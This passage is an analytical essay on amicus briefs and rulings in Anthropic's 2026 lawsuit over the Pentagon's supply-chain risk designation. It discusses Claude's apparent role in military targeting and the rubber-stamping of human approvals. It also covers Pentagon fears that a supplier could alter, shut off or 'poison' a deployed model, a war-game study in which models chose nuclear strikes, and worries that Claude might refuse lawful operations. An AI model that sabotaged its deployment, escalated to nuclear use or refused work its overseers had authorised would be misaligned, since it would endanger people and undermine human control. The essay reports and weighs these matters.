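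The Supreme Court had recently strengthened the general principle behind their argument. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended a 40-year practice of accepting agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. The D.C. Circuit had drawn a related distinction in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), one of the cases Anthropic mainly relied on. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy training site in Oregon. The court would not review his finding of a security threat, but it held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

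Even *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* is consistent with the distinction the former judges draw, because the government's view that training helps terrorist groups is a factual judgment.

But fact and law are hard to separate on some points that mattered to this case, including the finding that less intrusive measures were not "reasonably available." Whether a measure was available is partly a legal question because it depends on what procurement law permits, while its reasonableness depends on how quickly soldiers needed the software and what could have gone wrong in the meantime. *Loper Bright* itself allows Congress to leave some judgments to officials, and Congress may do so by using a word like "reasonably."

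The government could also get around the distinction by accepting the former judges' narrow reading of the law and saying that it feared real sabotage. The dispute would then be about how likely sabotage was, and the judges' own principle would favor Hegseth. Anthropic's best reply would be the security officials' charge of pretext, because a court has no reason to defer to a fear that an official did not have. Anthropic therefore needed both the judges' argument that the court should read the statute for itself and the officials' reasons for doubting the government's account of the facts.

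The former judges had a professional stake, though not a financial one, because they were defending the authority of the courts where they had worked. Their experience gives some credibility to the brief's practical claim that courts can handle security cases without disaster. Having 149 signatories adds little, because more signatures don't make a legal argument sounder.

They filed nothing in California in March. On April 22, two weeks after the D.C. court refused the stay, they filed another brief there, about a third longer than their earlier one. They did not make the argument to Judge Lin until June 26, during the summary-judgment round.

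### The investors

The Freedom Economy Business Association led a group of investors that filed in both courts on March 13. Their law firm, Norton Law, calls them "values-led investors," people and funds that choose companies partly for the companies' principles. The firm says they argued that the government had punished Anthropic far beyond defense contracting, misapplied the supply-chain law, and violated the First Amendment by targeting the company's views on AI.

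They added an explanation of why investors should care. Investors need to estimate what could go wrong with a company, and the legal process makes some of those risks predictable. They can read a contract and see that the Pentagon may cancel it, but it is much harder to estimate the chance that a cabinet secretary will try to stop every military contractor from doing business with the company. That concern is fair, at least about Hegseth's attempted boycott.

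The investors also argued that they had a constitutional interest of their own, because they exercise their freedom of association when they choose companies whose principles they share. Courts protect people who join together to express their views, and some investors clearly do buy shares for that reason. But if a penalty on a company violated the rights of its like-minded shareholders, almost any fine could become a First Amendment case. The argument is better as an explanation of why these investors wrote than as a separate reason to rule for Anthropic.

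The list of signers grew from nine names to fourteen. The D.C. docket for March 13 lists the Freedom Economy Business Association and eight others, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Anthropic's own list of participants in the stay round, which preceded the April filing, has twelve names. It adds Humanize Wealth, John O'Farrell and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of mostly religious investors. The American Federation of Teachers and the investment firm Adasina Social Capital joined on April 22. A teachers' union is an unusual member of an investors' group, but it presumably joined because its members depend on large public pension funds.

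In the last change, the docket entry for a corrected brief on April 28 omits Omidyar Network and adds the Institute for Progress, which had already signed the Foundation for American Innovation's brief. The brief's length stayed at 3,125 words. Omidyar may have withdrawn, but a clerical mistake is at least as likely. The California docket contains a similar error, recording a motion by AFGE's lawyer as Anthropic's.

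Omidyar Network is the signer with a known stake in Anthropic, which it disclosed when announcing the purchase. Its chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, had called an acquaintance at Anthropic to ask whether the company would like a shareholder who was there "for the returns, but also for the impact considerations," according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. He was too late for a $750 million funding round but soon heard of another chance to buy. ImpactAlpha's *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha* reports that the impact investors bought $5 million in shares two years before the dispute. Anthropic's valuation had multiplied by March 2026, so the shares were presumably worth far more.

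Norton Law's description of the brief mentions the signers' principles but not any shares, which the court's corporate-disclosure rules do not cover.

The investment gave Omidyar Network a financial reason to want Anthropic to win, but it does not show that the firm's stated principles were insincere. The brief was consistent with the reasons the firm had given publicly for investing. When it announced the purchase, it said it hoped that "mission-aligned investors" would help protect Anthropic's commitment to safety. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Kubzansky called the refusal "our investment thesis in action."

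Other shareholders were less enthusiastic. Fortune (2026) interviewed six Anthropic investors and reported on March 5 that they disagreed about the dispute. One was "disappointed" at how matters with national-security implications were being aired. Investors had a great deal to lose, because Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation and many people expected it to go public soon. The fourteen signers spoke up because they liked Anthropic's stand, so their brief is a poor guide to what shareholders as a whole wanted.

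## Those who backed neither side, the government's supporter and the sceptics

On March 13, the day the investors and the theologians filed in California, four human-rights and technology groups filed a brief with Judge Lin that supported neither party. They thought Anthropic's two restrictions left out the Pentagon's most dangerous existing use of Claude, which was helping to choose targets in Iran. On April 23, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. case. Outside the courts, several writers who disliked the designation doubted that Anthropic deserved much admiration.

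### The case against both parties

The four groups were the Abolitionist Law Center, which fights what it calls state and corporate violence; Access Now, which defends digital rights; the Center for Constitutional Rights, which has brought international-law claims in American courts for decades; and Tech Justice Law, which litigates over AI safety. A Dutch organization that investigates multinational companies joined them on June 24 in an updated version of the brief, Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026).

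Anthropic's weapons restriction covers systems that attack without meaningful human oversight, so the Pentagon could let Claude recommend targets as long as a person approved each strike. The groups argued that this approval had become a formality.

Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting software, which combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence. The groups wrote that such software has cut the "kill chain," the process of identifying, tracking and killing a target, from days or weeks to seconds. But the law of war requires someone to judge before an attack whether the target is military, whether the attack is necessary and whether the harm to civilians would be disproportionate to the military gain. An officer cannot read the terabytes of data behind a recommendation in a few seconds. The groups argued that checking the data properly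 would use up much of the time saved, so the Pentagon can keep that speed only by skipping the judgment the law requires.

The groups did not expect the officer to catch many mistakes. People who supervise automated systems tend to accept their recommendations, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In one experiment they cited, 39 of 40 participants followed faulty automated advice even though they could have checked it. The American system also reportedly writes a legal justification for each strike it recommends, which gives a busy officer another reason to agree.

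The claim that speed is possible only by breaking the law is too strong. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to gather the intelligence on a building and half an hour to decide whether attacking it would be lawful. Software that cuts the four hours to one minute makes the whole process almost nine times as fast without shortening the legal review. But the review then takes up nearly all of the remaining time, so the groups were right that commanders will be tempted to shorten it, especially in a department whose AI strategy includes the phrase "speed wins."

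One could also read Anthropic's restriction more strictly than the groups did. A person who approves a strike in five seconds is arguably not overseeing it in any meaningful way, so the restriction would already forbid the practice. The Catholic theologians, who wanted a real human judgment before every attack, would probably agree. Anthropic does not seem to have read its own terms that way. Its rules for ordinary customers forbid using Claude to track people without their consent, including for "battlefield management applications," but the military version had looser rules.

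### What the groups alleged about Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, the day after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic. The human-rights groups wrote that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology there "to commit violations of international law." They relied on press reports, United Nations documents, a Pentagon press briefing and Anthropic's filings in the case.

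Their evidence that the military used Claude is strong. They cited a Washington Post report of March 4 that Claude, working inside Maven, had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them and supplied their coordinates. Anthropic said in its own motion for summary judgment that a senior American official had acknowledged the use of Claude in operations in Iran. Fortune also reported that the military was still using Claude a week into the war (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

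Plenty of evidence also shows that many civilians died. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,750 targets in the first 24 hours and over 15,000 in the first two weeks. Estimates from early April put the death toll above 3,600, including over 1,700 civilians. The worst case in the brief is a girls' elementary school in southern Iran, where 175 people died, nearly all of them children aged seven to twelve. A preliminary American investigation found that the United States had struck the school with a Tomahawk missile.

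The groups had much less evidence that Claude caused any of these deaths. They wrote only that the high civilian toll "may reflect" errors Claude is prone to. Outdated targeting data reportedly caused the strike on the school, which can mislead a human planner as easily as a machine, and the groups cited no evidence that Claude had recommended the school as a target. Their totals also combine deaths from American strikes with deaths from strikes by Israel, which uses other AI products.

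Their most specific evidence of approvals in seconds comes from Gaza, where Israeli soldiers using a different system reportedly sometimes checked only that a target was male. For Iran, they had an expert's comment in The Guardian that officers now had "a much narrower time band" in which to evaluate a recommendation. The number of strikes does not show that approvals there took seconds. Half an hour of legal review for each of the first day's 1,750 targets would take 875 hours, the equivalent of about 37 people working around the clock, which two large militaries could easily have provided. Planners had probably also approved many of those targets before the war began.

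The groups also cited a war-game study in which leading AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, chose nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the simulations. That result is alarming, but it is not good evidence of how Claude performs inside Maven, because deciding whether to escalate an imaginary war is a different task from sorting satellite images.

They went furthest in calling the attacks war crimes. The offenses they listed under the American War Crimes Act include *willful* killing. An officer who approves a target too quickly and hits a school by mistake may have violated the duty to take precautions without committing that crime. Trump's public threats, such as his April 7 warning that "a whole civilization will die tonight," bear more directly on intent but are not evidence of how officers chose the targets they had already hit.

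The groups held Anthropic responsible as well. The company had told Lin in a declaration that its government models were "instructed to assume" that Pentagon users were acting under lawful authority. The groups took this to mean that Anthropic was knowingly supplying a tool that did not check whether each request was legal, and they wrote that its permissive policies could be evidence of complicity. They warned that executives, as well as soldiers and officials, could face prosecution abroad, because many countries' courts can try war crimes wherever they happen. A prosecutor would still have to connect a particular crime to what the company knew and did.

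Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon seems to have replied to the brief in public. The groups quoted one relevant statement from Anthropic's complaint, that Claude could not perform lethal military tasks responsibly "without human oversight." That statement leaves open how much oversight is enough. Emil Michael had said in February that the Pentagon already had many regulations on autonomy.

The groups asked Lin to remind both sides that the laws of war bind them. Neither party had asked her to decide whether any strike was lawful, so even if she agreed with the groups entirely, she could do little more than add a warning to her opinion. The brief matters more for how people see Anthropic's position, because anyone who supported the company for keeping Claude out of the killing had misunderstood what it was refusing to do. In Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations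 Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), the groups' announcement of the March version, Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law called the company's restrictions "meager" and complained that they also permitted mass surveillance of non-citizens living in the United States.

### The Pentagon's answer

Michael explained the Pentagon's position weeks before Anthropic sued. He told reporters that Congress writes the bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and everyone else complies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He thought a company that added its own rules was making a decision that belonged to the president, Congress and the agencies. He said he wanted safeguards on military AI, but ones "tuned for military applications."

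He also had a practical objection. In the negotiations he repeatedly described emergencies, such as a swarm of drones approaching a military base too fast for people to react. By his account, Anthropic kept answering that it would use its own judgment in cases outside its terms. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he recalled saying, as quoted by Pirate Wires. The Republic reported that he also traced the dispute to a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defense system.

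These examples support Michael's case, since hardly anyone wants a soldier to approve each shot at an incoming missile. They are also the easiest to handle in a contract. Alexander Turner's proposal to Google made an exception for this kind of defense, and a similar clause could have met his concern without permitting every lawful use.

Michael became worried about depending on Anthropic in January, after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. The company has described this as a routine question, but Michael took it as a threat. Ma quotes him describing a "whoa moment" when Pentagon leaders realized that Claude might refuse to work in the next such operation and leave troops in danger. Claude was then the only AI model the Pentagon had authorized for classified work.

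Government lawyers made the wartime version of this argument to Lin on March 17. They wrote that Anthropic's terms had become "unacceptable to the Executive Branch" for reasons of national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026). They warned that a supplier with a veto could "preemptively alter the behavior of its model," according to The Deep Dive's *DOJ Responds to Anthropic in Pentagon Lawsuit, Calls Blacklist ‘Lawful and Reasonable’*. They also argued that refusing a contract term is conduct, which the First Amendment does not protect as it protects speech.

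Michael wanted to avoid dependence by having several suppliers. He brought in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, was trying to add Google, and said he wanted "all of them" on the same terms because he needed redundancy. That is a sensible answer to the danger he described, because other models protect an operation if Claude refuses or breaks down. But banning Claude leaves the Pentagon with one fewer model to fall back on.

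### Joel Thayer's brief for the government

Thayer is a lawyer and a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded. The institute's chief legal affairs officer summarized his brief on the day he filed it (O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). Thayer had made much of the same argument a month earlier (Thayer (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*).

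The argument starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can question a secretary of defense, but neither can dismiss Dario Amodei. If the military builds Claude into its operations and Anthropic can decide which lawful ones Claude helps with, an unelected executive has some control over how the country fights, however good his intentions are.

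Thayer then turned to the supply chain, arguing that a supplier's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access" to critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage. A pilot who loses a navigation system mid-mission is in the same danger whether an enemy disabled it or the manufacturer decided the mission fell outside its terms. In Thayer's view, officials responsible for the pilot should be able to act on either possibility before it happens.

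He also thought Anthropic had no right to be surprised, because it is a sophisticated company that chose to sell to the military, became deeply involved in national-security work and presented its technology as important to American power. O'Neill accused it of wanting to be treated as the future of that power "right up until American power asks something of it." Thayer found its restrictions "extremely vague," and a vague limit gives more authority to whoever interprets it. He feared that Anthropic might next pressure contractors such as Palantir.

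Thayer also based an argument on Amodei's warnings about AI. Amodei has written that the technology could become the most serious national-security threat in a century, and Thayer said that Amodei puts the chance that it will destroy humanity at 25 percent. Thayer asked what moral high ground someone who builds such a technology can claim. His question is also awkward for Anthropic because the more dangerous a technology is, the harder it is to defend leaving decisions about it to the company that sells it.

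These arguments make a good case for refusing Anthropic's terms, but a weaker one for the designation. Thayer gave his view of the Pentagon's concern "legal mechanisms aside," but Anthropic and most of its supporters were challenging the legal mechanism. He also expected a simple ending in which the government "uses another AI system," and wrote that hundreds of companies wanted the work. If Claude is that easy to replace, the Pentagon does not need to call Anthropic a danger to national security.

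"Veto" is also a strong word for what Anthropic had. The company could not enforce its restrictions on Pentagon systems, so, unlike the manufacturer of the pilot's navigation system, it could not have stopped a mission halfway through. It could have complained afterwards, sued or declined to supply the next version.

By August, after Lin's final ruling, Thayer had come to agree with her that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, and had accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He still objected to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems and keeps a veto over lawful operations. Many of Anthropic's supporters could have shared that objection and questioned only how the Pentagon may respond to such a supplier.

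Thayer was alone, but that is weak evidence of how many people agreed with him. The government's own lawyers filed a 12,966-word brief in the D.C. case, and people who were satisfied with those lawyers had little reason to write another. Companies that hoped to replace Anthropic also had a reason to stay quiet, since openly supporting the designation would have annoyed many of their engineers.

### Dobrygowski on moral authority

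Daniel Dobrygowski called Anthropic's supporters an unlikely coalition, but he did not mean it as praise. He is a lawyer at the security company Sophos, teaches at Columbia University and used to lead work on trustworthy technology at the World Economic Forum. In his essay of April 14 he wrote that Amodei looks to many people like Martin Luther facing an inquisition, but that the true story of Anthropic's commitment to safety is "more complicated."

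Dobrygowski wrote that technology executives, who for years promised that each new product would make the world better, now make claims about right and wrong. Sam Altman has presented OpenAI's work as a mission to save humanity, and Palantir's Alex Karp talks about rescuing Western civilization. Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen pose as defenders of free speech, and the investor Peter Thiel lectures about the Antichrist.

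Dobrygowski thought they had changed their message because the old one had stopped working. He cited a 2025 survey by the public-relations firm Edelman in which only 44 percent of people worldwide expected businesses to use AI in ways they approved of. In a Pew Research Center survey, 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next two decades, and 35 percent expected a negative one. Moral authority is valuable to companies that so few people trust. He also noted that most of the rival moralists share investors and customers, and that Anthropic still does business with Palantir.

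The surveys show that trust is low, but not why executives speak as they do. The explanation also fits Anthropic less well than some of the others. Its rules for the military included both restrictions long before they brought it any publicity, so it did not invent them for that purpose, though it may have enjoyed the publicity later.

Dobrygowski thought it "too easy" to dismiss these disputes as marketing, because engineers really do struggle with what they build and because the questions concern people's livelihoods, their freedom to act and the future of democracy. He worried most about lock-in. Once people have organized their work and institutions around a technology, its early design choices are hard to undo, and he expected the same of early moral choices. A few executives and investors could settle those moral choices for generations, and he suspected that some oppose regulation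 for that reason.

He wanted the public to decide through its institutions, including elected governments that regulate technology. He thought ordinary people, advocacy groups and religious leaders were better prepared for this than the executives, because they had been thinking about technology and morality since the Industrial Revolution. His examples were the modern Jewish interpretation of *tikkun olam*, or repairing the world, and Catholic teaching on work and dignity since the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* of 1891. He saw current fights over data centers and surveillance as signs that people were already asserting their values against the companies.

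The essay is a better guide to the public argument than to the lawsuits. Dobrygowski wrote that the dispute was about who decides what is right and wrong when the military uses AI. The judges had the narrower task of deciding whether officials had used their powers lawfully. Several of the supporters he grouped together, such as the trade associations, had taken care to avoid the moral question.

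### Posturing, and a cookie for Dario

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders had been harsher in March, in an essay for The Guardian that Schneier reposted on his own site on March 6 (Schneier, in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*). They called the Pentagon's threats vindictive but saw the rest of the dispute as a normal disagreement between a buyer and a seller. They argued that the Pentagon buys tanks and hand grenades, which have no ethical guardrails, and may reasonably want AI without them. They called Amodei's stance admirable but "primarily posturing," because Anthropic knew what it was getting into when it partnered with Palantir in 2024 and the Pentagon in 2025.

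Schneier and Sanders explained the posturing with economics. The leading AI models perform so similarly that users prefer the best ones to the second or even the tenth best only about six times out of ten. When products are that alike, a reputation for morality can win customers, and they thought that reputation could well be worth more to Anthropic than the contracts it lost.

That calculation leaves out much of what Anthropic risked. Amodei knew from Hegseth's threats that he might lose more than a contract. The company later gave the D.C. judges evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Amodei may have thought Hegseth was bluffing, or expected the publicity to make up for any losses, and downloads of Claude did rise. But this was a large risk to take for publicity. The comparison of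 models also has little bearing on classified networks, where Michael had discovered that the Pentagon had no alternative ready.

The technology writer Anil Dash was glad of the refusal but saw no reason to celebrate it. In *A Cookie for Dario?* (Dash, 2026), dated February 28, he wrote that refusing to help with war crimes is the least anyone should expect of a company. He was not reassured by the words "lawful purposes" from an administration that called its bombing of unknown targets in international waters legal. He also suspected that refusing had been easy, because selling to the Pentagon means a lot of paperwork and dull features that ordinary users don't want. He thought it could also drive away expensive engineers who had joined Anthropic because it seemed more decent than its rivals.

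Dash was probably right about the engineers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Amodei's position had won support from his employees and could help with recruiting before an expected stock-market listing. Dash was less convincing about the paperwork, because Anthropic had already done much of it. The company had its security clearances, and Michael described it as "deeply embedded" in the department. Its refusal put at risk the return on work it had already paid for.

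### Whether mixed motives matter

The legal arguments would be no weaker if the critics were right that Amodei refused partly to please his staff and attract customers, and that Microsoft filed partly to protect its sales. Whether Section 4713 covers a supplier that openly limits the use of its product does not depend on who profits. Courts also generally protect speech on public matters when the speaker, such as a newspaper, makes money from it, and Hegseth's motives mattered most in the retaliation claim.

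Supporters' motives matter when their claims have to be taken on trust. When the trade associations reported that unnamed members were struggling to replace Claude, a judge had good reason to consider who those members might be. Predictions that the designation would drive companies out of defense work deserve the same caution, because they came largely from groups that wanted it lifted.

They matter even more to anyone who hopes companies will keep such limits. Schneier and Sanders warned against relying on a "corporate hero" to stop a government from adopting AI for war or surveillance. A company that keeps a restriction because it is good for business may drop it once it becomes expensive. Google, which gave up Project Maven in 2018, accepted the Pentagon's terms in 2026. A court victory could protect Anthropic's right to refuse without obliging it to keep refusing.

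### Which elected officials should decide

Almost everyone in this argument, including Amodei, wanted elected officials to set the rules. In a February 28 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he called on Congress to establish guardrails. Thayer thought Anthropic should take its worries about surveillance to Congress instead of putting them in a contract. Schneier and Sanders wanted new legal limits on military uses of AI that the public finds unacceptable, and stronger protections for companies that sell to the government.

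The Pentagon has the best claim to decide how to fight a particular battle, because Congress cannot vote on each target and Anthropic's managers have neither the information nor the authority to choose one. Its claim is weaker on domestic surveillance, where the officials who want to use a power would also be the first to decide whether it is lawful. Michael objected to a company imposing rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed," but Congress had not addressed AI analysis of purchased location data, let alone approved it, and its inaction is a poor substitute for a democratic decision.

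Congress wrote the two statutes that Hegseth used and put conditions in both. An official who tells a company to respect what Congress has passed must also respect those conditions when punishing the company. The Pentagon therefore can't use the democratic argument to defend the designation if Hegseth went beyond what Congress allowed.

Until Congress acts, a company that declines to sell for a certain purpose does not set national policy if the government can buy from someone else. In January, when Claude was the only model on the classified networks, the Pentagon could not easily do that, and Michael's complaint was strong. It was much weaker once OpenAI and xAI had agreed to his terms. Letting Anthropic refuse and the Pentagon buy elsewhere would have respected both sides. The forecaster Peter Wildeford came close to this view on the day of Hegseth's deadline, when he wrote that the Pentagon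 had "a legitimate principle, and a terrible strategy for enforcing it" (Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*).

Copying Anthropic's two restrictions into law would not satisfy the human-rights groups, because an officer could still approve Claude's targets within seconds. Congress would have to specify what the officer must check before a strike, and require records that would let an investigator confirm later whether the checks were done.

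## How the courts answered the supporters' arguments

Between March and September 2026, Anthropic won two rulings in San Francisco and lost two in Washington. Judge Lin cited amicus briefs in both her opinions, mainly to show how the government's actions affected people other than Anthropic. She cited none when interpreting the supply-chain statute. The D.C. judges named all twelve briefs when they admitted them in April, but mentioned none in their reasons for refusing a stay.

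### The preliminary injunction of March 26

Lin began her March opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California by saying that whether the Pentagon or a private company should determine which uses of AI are safe was a policy question "not for this Court to answer." That left the theologians' moral argument outside the case, along with most of the Pentagon's argument about who should set limits on military AI. Everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a supplier that allowed all lawful uses. Lin had to decide whether the government had broken the law by going further.

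The judge thought the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To show retaliation, Anthropic had to prove that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary speaker from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet.

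Lin drew on two amicus briefs in finding that the measures discouraged speech. She quoted the 37 OpenAI and Google employees, who warned that the measures chilled professional debate about the risks of AI. She also cited the investors, who said they needed companies to speak freely so that investors could support the "principles and values" they cared about. But the government did not dispute this part of the test, so Anthropic would have won it without the briefs.

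Motive mattered far more, and Lin relied on the officials' own words to judge it. The government argued that nothing would have happened to Anthropic if it had accepted the contract term. Lin rejected that comparison because the government had to show it would have imposed the same measures on a company that refused the term privately. Anthropic's restrictions had applied for as long as the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, and nobody had called the company a potential saboteur until the dispute became public.

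That timing helps Anthropic's case, but the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" was also fairly new, and the publicity grew out of Anthropic's refusal. Timing alone therefore cannot separate the effect of the publicity from that of the refusal. Michael's risk memorandum is better evidence because it gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation.

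Lin read Section 3252 as covering "covert acts or hacks," and found it hard to see how a company could sabotage a system by announcing its terms. Alan Rozenshtein had made nearly the same argument. Lin assumed for the sake of argument that an American company could be an "adversary," so she did not rule on several supporters' broader claim that Congress had meant only foreign enemies.

Lin drew on the briefs more in her account of the facts. She cited the App Association on how customers use Claude and on small developers' uncertainty about Claude Code and open-source packages. She took the question of whether the Pentagon would reject Claude's code in an "already-shipping product" from the trade associations. One brief, which she did not name, called the government's measures "attempted corporate murder." Lin answered that they might not be murder but would cripple Anthropic.

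She also wrote that "numerous amici" had described harm to the public interest, including less open discussion of AI safety. The briefs were probably most useful on this point, because Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate that harm.

The government's lawyer had answered some of the suppliers' questions at the hearing two days earlier. He agreed that the Section 3252 designation allowed a contractor to use Claude Code under a general license to write software for a national-security system, and said the Pentagon would not drop contractors for using Claude in unrelated work. Small developers would have worried much less if the Pentagon had put those answers in writing three weeks earlier. But the answers did not cover the Section 4713 designation, and the Pentagon refused to agree to an order blocking Hegseth's boycott. When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced a boycott with no legal effect,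 the lawyer said he didn't know.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation. It also barred the other agencies in the case from enforcing Trump's order. Anthropic had to post a $100 bond. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still move to another supplier by lawful means. Judge Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews her rulings, for an emergency stay. The government appealed but did not request a stay.

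### The refusal of a stay on April 8

Late on March 26, Anthropic sent the D.C. judges a letter about new legal authority with two attachments, presumably Lin's opinion and order. On April 8, the judges refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit did not say whether Anthropic was likely to win. It called the questions "novel and difficult" and said it had found little precedent on them. It decided the motion by comparing the harm to each side, the issue to which supporters could contribute most.

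The D.C. judges accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm but thought it was mainly financial. They saw a hearing before the designation as valuable to the company only as a way to keep profitable contracts. They also found that Anthropic had not shown any chilling of its own speech since it sued. Lin, by contrast, had asked whether the measures would discourage an ordinary speaker, and the employees and trade associations had described a danger to people who had not sued. A company willing to sue the Pentagon and keep criticizing it can rarely show that it has been silenced, so by focusing on Anthropic's own speech, the judges left out most of what these supporters had written about.

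On March 5, Amodei had reassured customers that the vast majority of them would be unaffected, and the judges quoted him as evidence that the financial harm to Anthropic was limited. They also cited Claude's rise in the app-store rankings as a sign that the dispute had brought the company some benefits.

The judges weighed the harm to Anthropic against the danger of forcing the military to prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor" during a war. They pointed out that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic for updates to a product with built-in safeguards, that the two had recently disagreed about military uses of Claude, and that their relationship had broken down. They described the choice as between "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology in wartime.

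The phrase "single private company" leaves out the costs to contractors and small suppliers that the trade associations and the App Association had described. The judges may have considered these costs small, or thought that any change of supplier would cause them, but they did not say. Microsoft, which had made the strongest argument about contractors' deadlines, had not filed in this court.

The comparison also overstated what a stay would have required. Lin's injunction had shown that a court could suspend a designation without making the Pentagon itself use Claude. The judges' argument was stronger for contractors, because without the designation some might have continued to put Claude into products for the Pentagon.

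The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and told both sides to address three issues. Two concerned jurisdiction, or whether the law let the court review this designation, which the trade associations addressed in their April brief. The third was whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. The OpenAI and Google employees, who build competing models, were better placed than most outsiders to explain this, but their April brief apparently repeated their March one, so it probably did not address the question.

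### The summary judgment of August 27

By the summer the government had given Lin its official record of the decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record "slim" in its August opinion. Michael's four-page memorandum contained the whole rationale for the designation. Lin ruled for Anthropic on retaliation, due process and the Section 3252 designation.

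The Pentagon had also changed its account of the danger. In a sworn declaration of March 17, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic's staff replied under oath that this was impossible. They said that the company cannot reach a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, that the model does not change by itself, and that an update means replacing it with a new one that the Pentagon tests first. Michael's next declaration, a week later, dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were warning that Anthropic might "poison" a future model.

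Lin thought this risk was no greater with Anthropic than with any other company whose AI is hard to inspect. The Pentagon's remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, which it had attributed largely to the company's public criticism. Lin wrote that the "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle the government to punish its critics.

In August, Lin cited only two amicus briefs, again on the effects of the government's actions. She quoted the trade associations at length about terminated contracts and members facing "a compliance crisis," and noted their fear that the same thing could happen to them without any "findings or process." She cited the AI employees, now 38 of them, on the damage to professional debate. The associations had not named any affected company, but Lin had little need to rely on their account, because Anthropic had submitted sworn evidence that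 contractors were reconsidering their use of Claude, and the government still did not dispute that its measures would discourage speech.

The judge did not use the employees' technical argument about hallucination and targeting in either of her opinions. She drew on Anthropic's own declarations and emails to describe its reasons for the two restrictions, and did not need to decide whether those reasons were right.

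#### Speech

In March, Lin left open whether statements in a private negotiation could be protected speech. In August, she held that Anthropic engaged in protected speech when it explained its limits to the Pentagon, "privately and publicly." That ruling helps with a difficulty in the free-speech groups' argument, which is that Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei published his refusal. Lin also pointed to Amodei's January essay, his February interview with *The New York Times* and press coverage of the negotiations. She found no sign in the record that the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic before the dispute became public.

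The government argued for the more lenient test that courts apply when officials act on the speech of employees or contractors rather than the general public. This test weighs the speaker's rights against the government's practical needs. Lin held that it did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. FIRE and its partners had made the same distinction between losing a contract and suffering a wider punishment. Lin added that Anthropic would also win under the lenient test, because the measures went much further than the stated risk could justify.

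At the hearing she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. He was "reticent to offer" an answer, but the Supreme Court had already settled the point in the Kansas trash hauler's case, which the free-speech groups cited.

The federal employees' union had supported Anthropic, but its own lawsuit had produced a precedent unfavorable to the company. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that hostile remarks accompanying Trump's order on collective bargaining did not prove retaliation, because the order itself contained no such language and he would have issued it anyway. Lin was bound by that ruling but distinguished it because Trump and Hegseth had put their insults in the same posts that announced the measures against Anthropic.

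The judge did not rule on the free-speech groups' more ambitious claim that forcing changes to Claude would compel Anthropic to speak. In a footnote, she also left undecided Anthropic's own argument that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. Her ruling therefore protects Amodei's statements about AI without settling whether Claude's answers are speech. It gives AI companies no new constitutional defense against regulation of their models' output.

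#### Notice and procedure

On due process, Lin had to identify something the government could not take from Anthropic without notice. Damage to a reputation qualifies only if it comes with the loss of a legal right. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court considered a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of heavy drinkers and forbid anyone to sell them liquor. It held that the people on the list were entitled to a hearing. The government had likewise called Anthropic a danger and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

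With notice, Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to switch Claude off. Lin saw no emergency that justified skipping notice, since the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for six months. She relied heavily on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that Hesai Technology should have had notice and a chance to respond before the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company.

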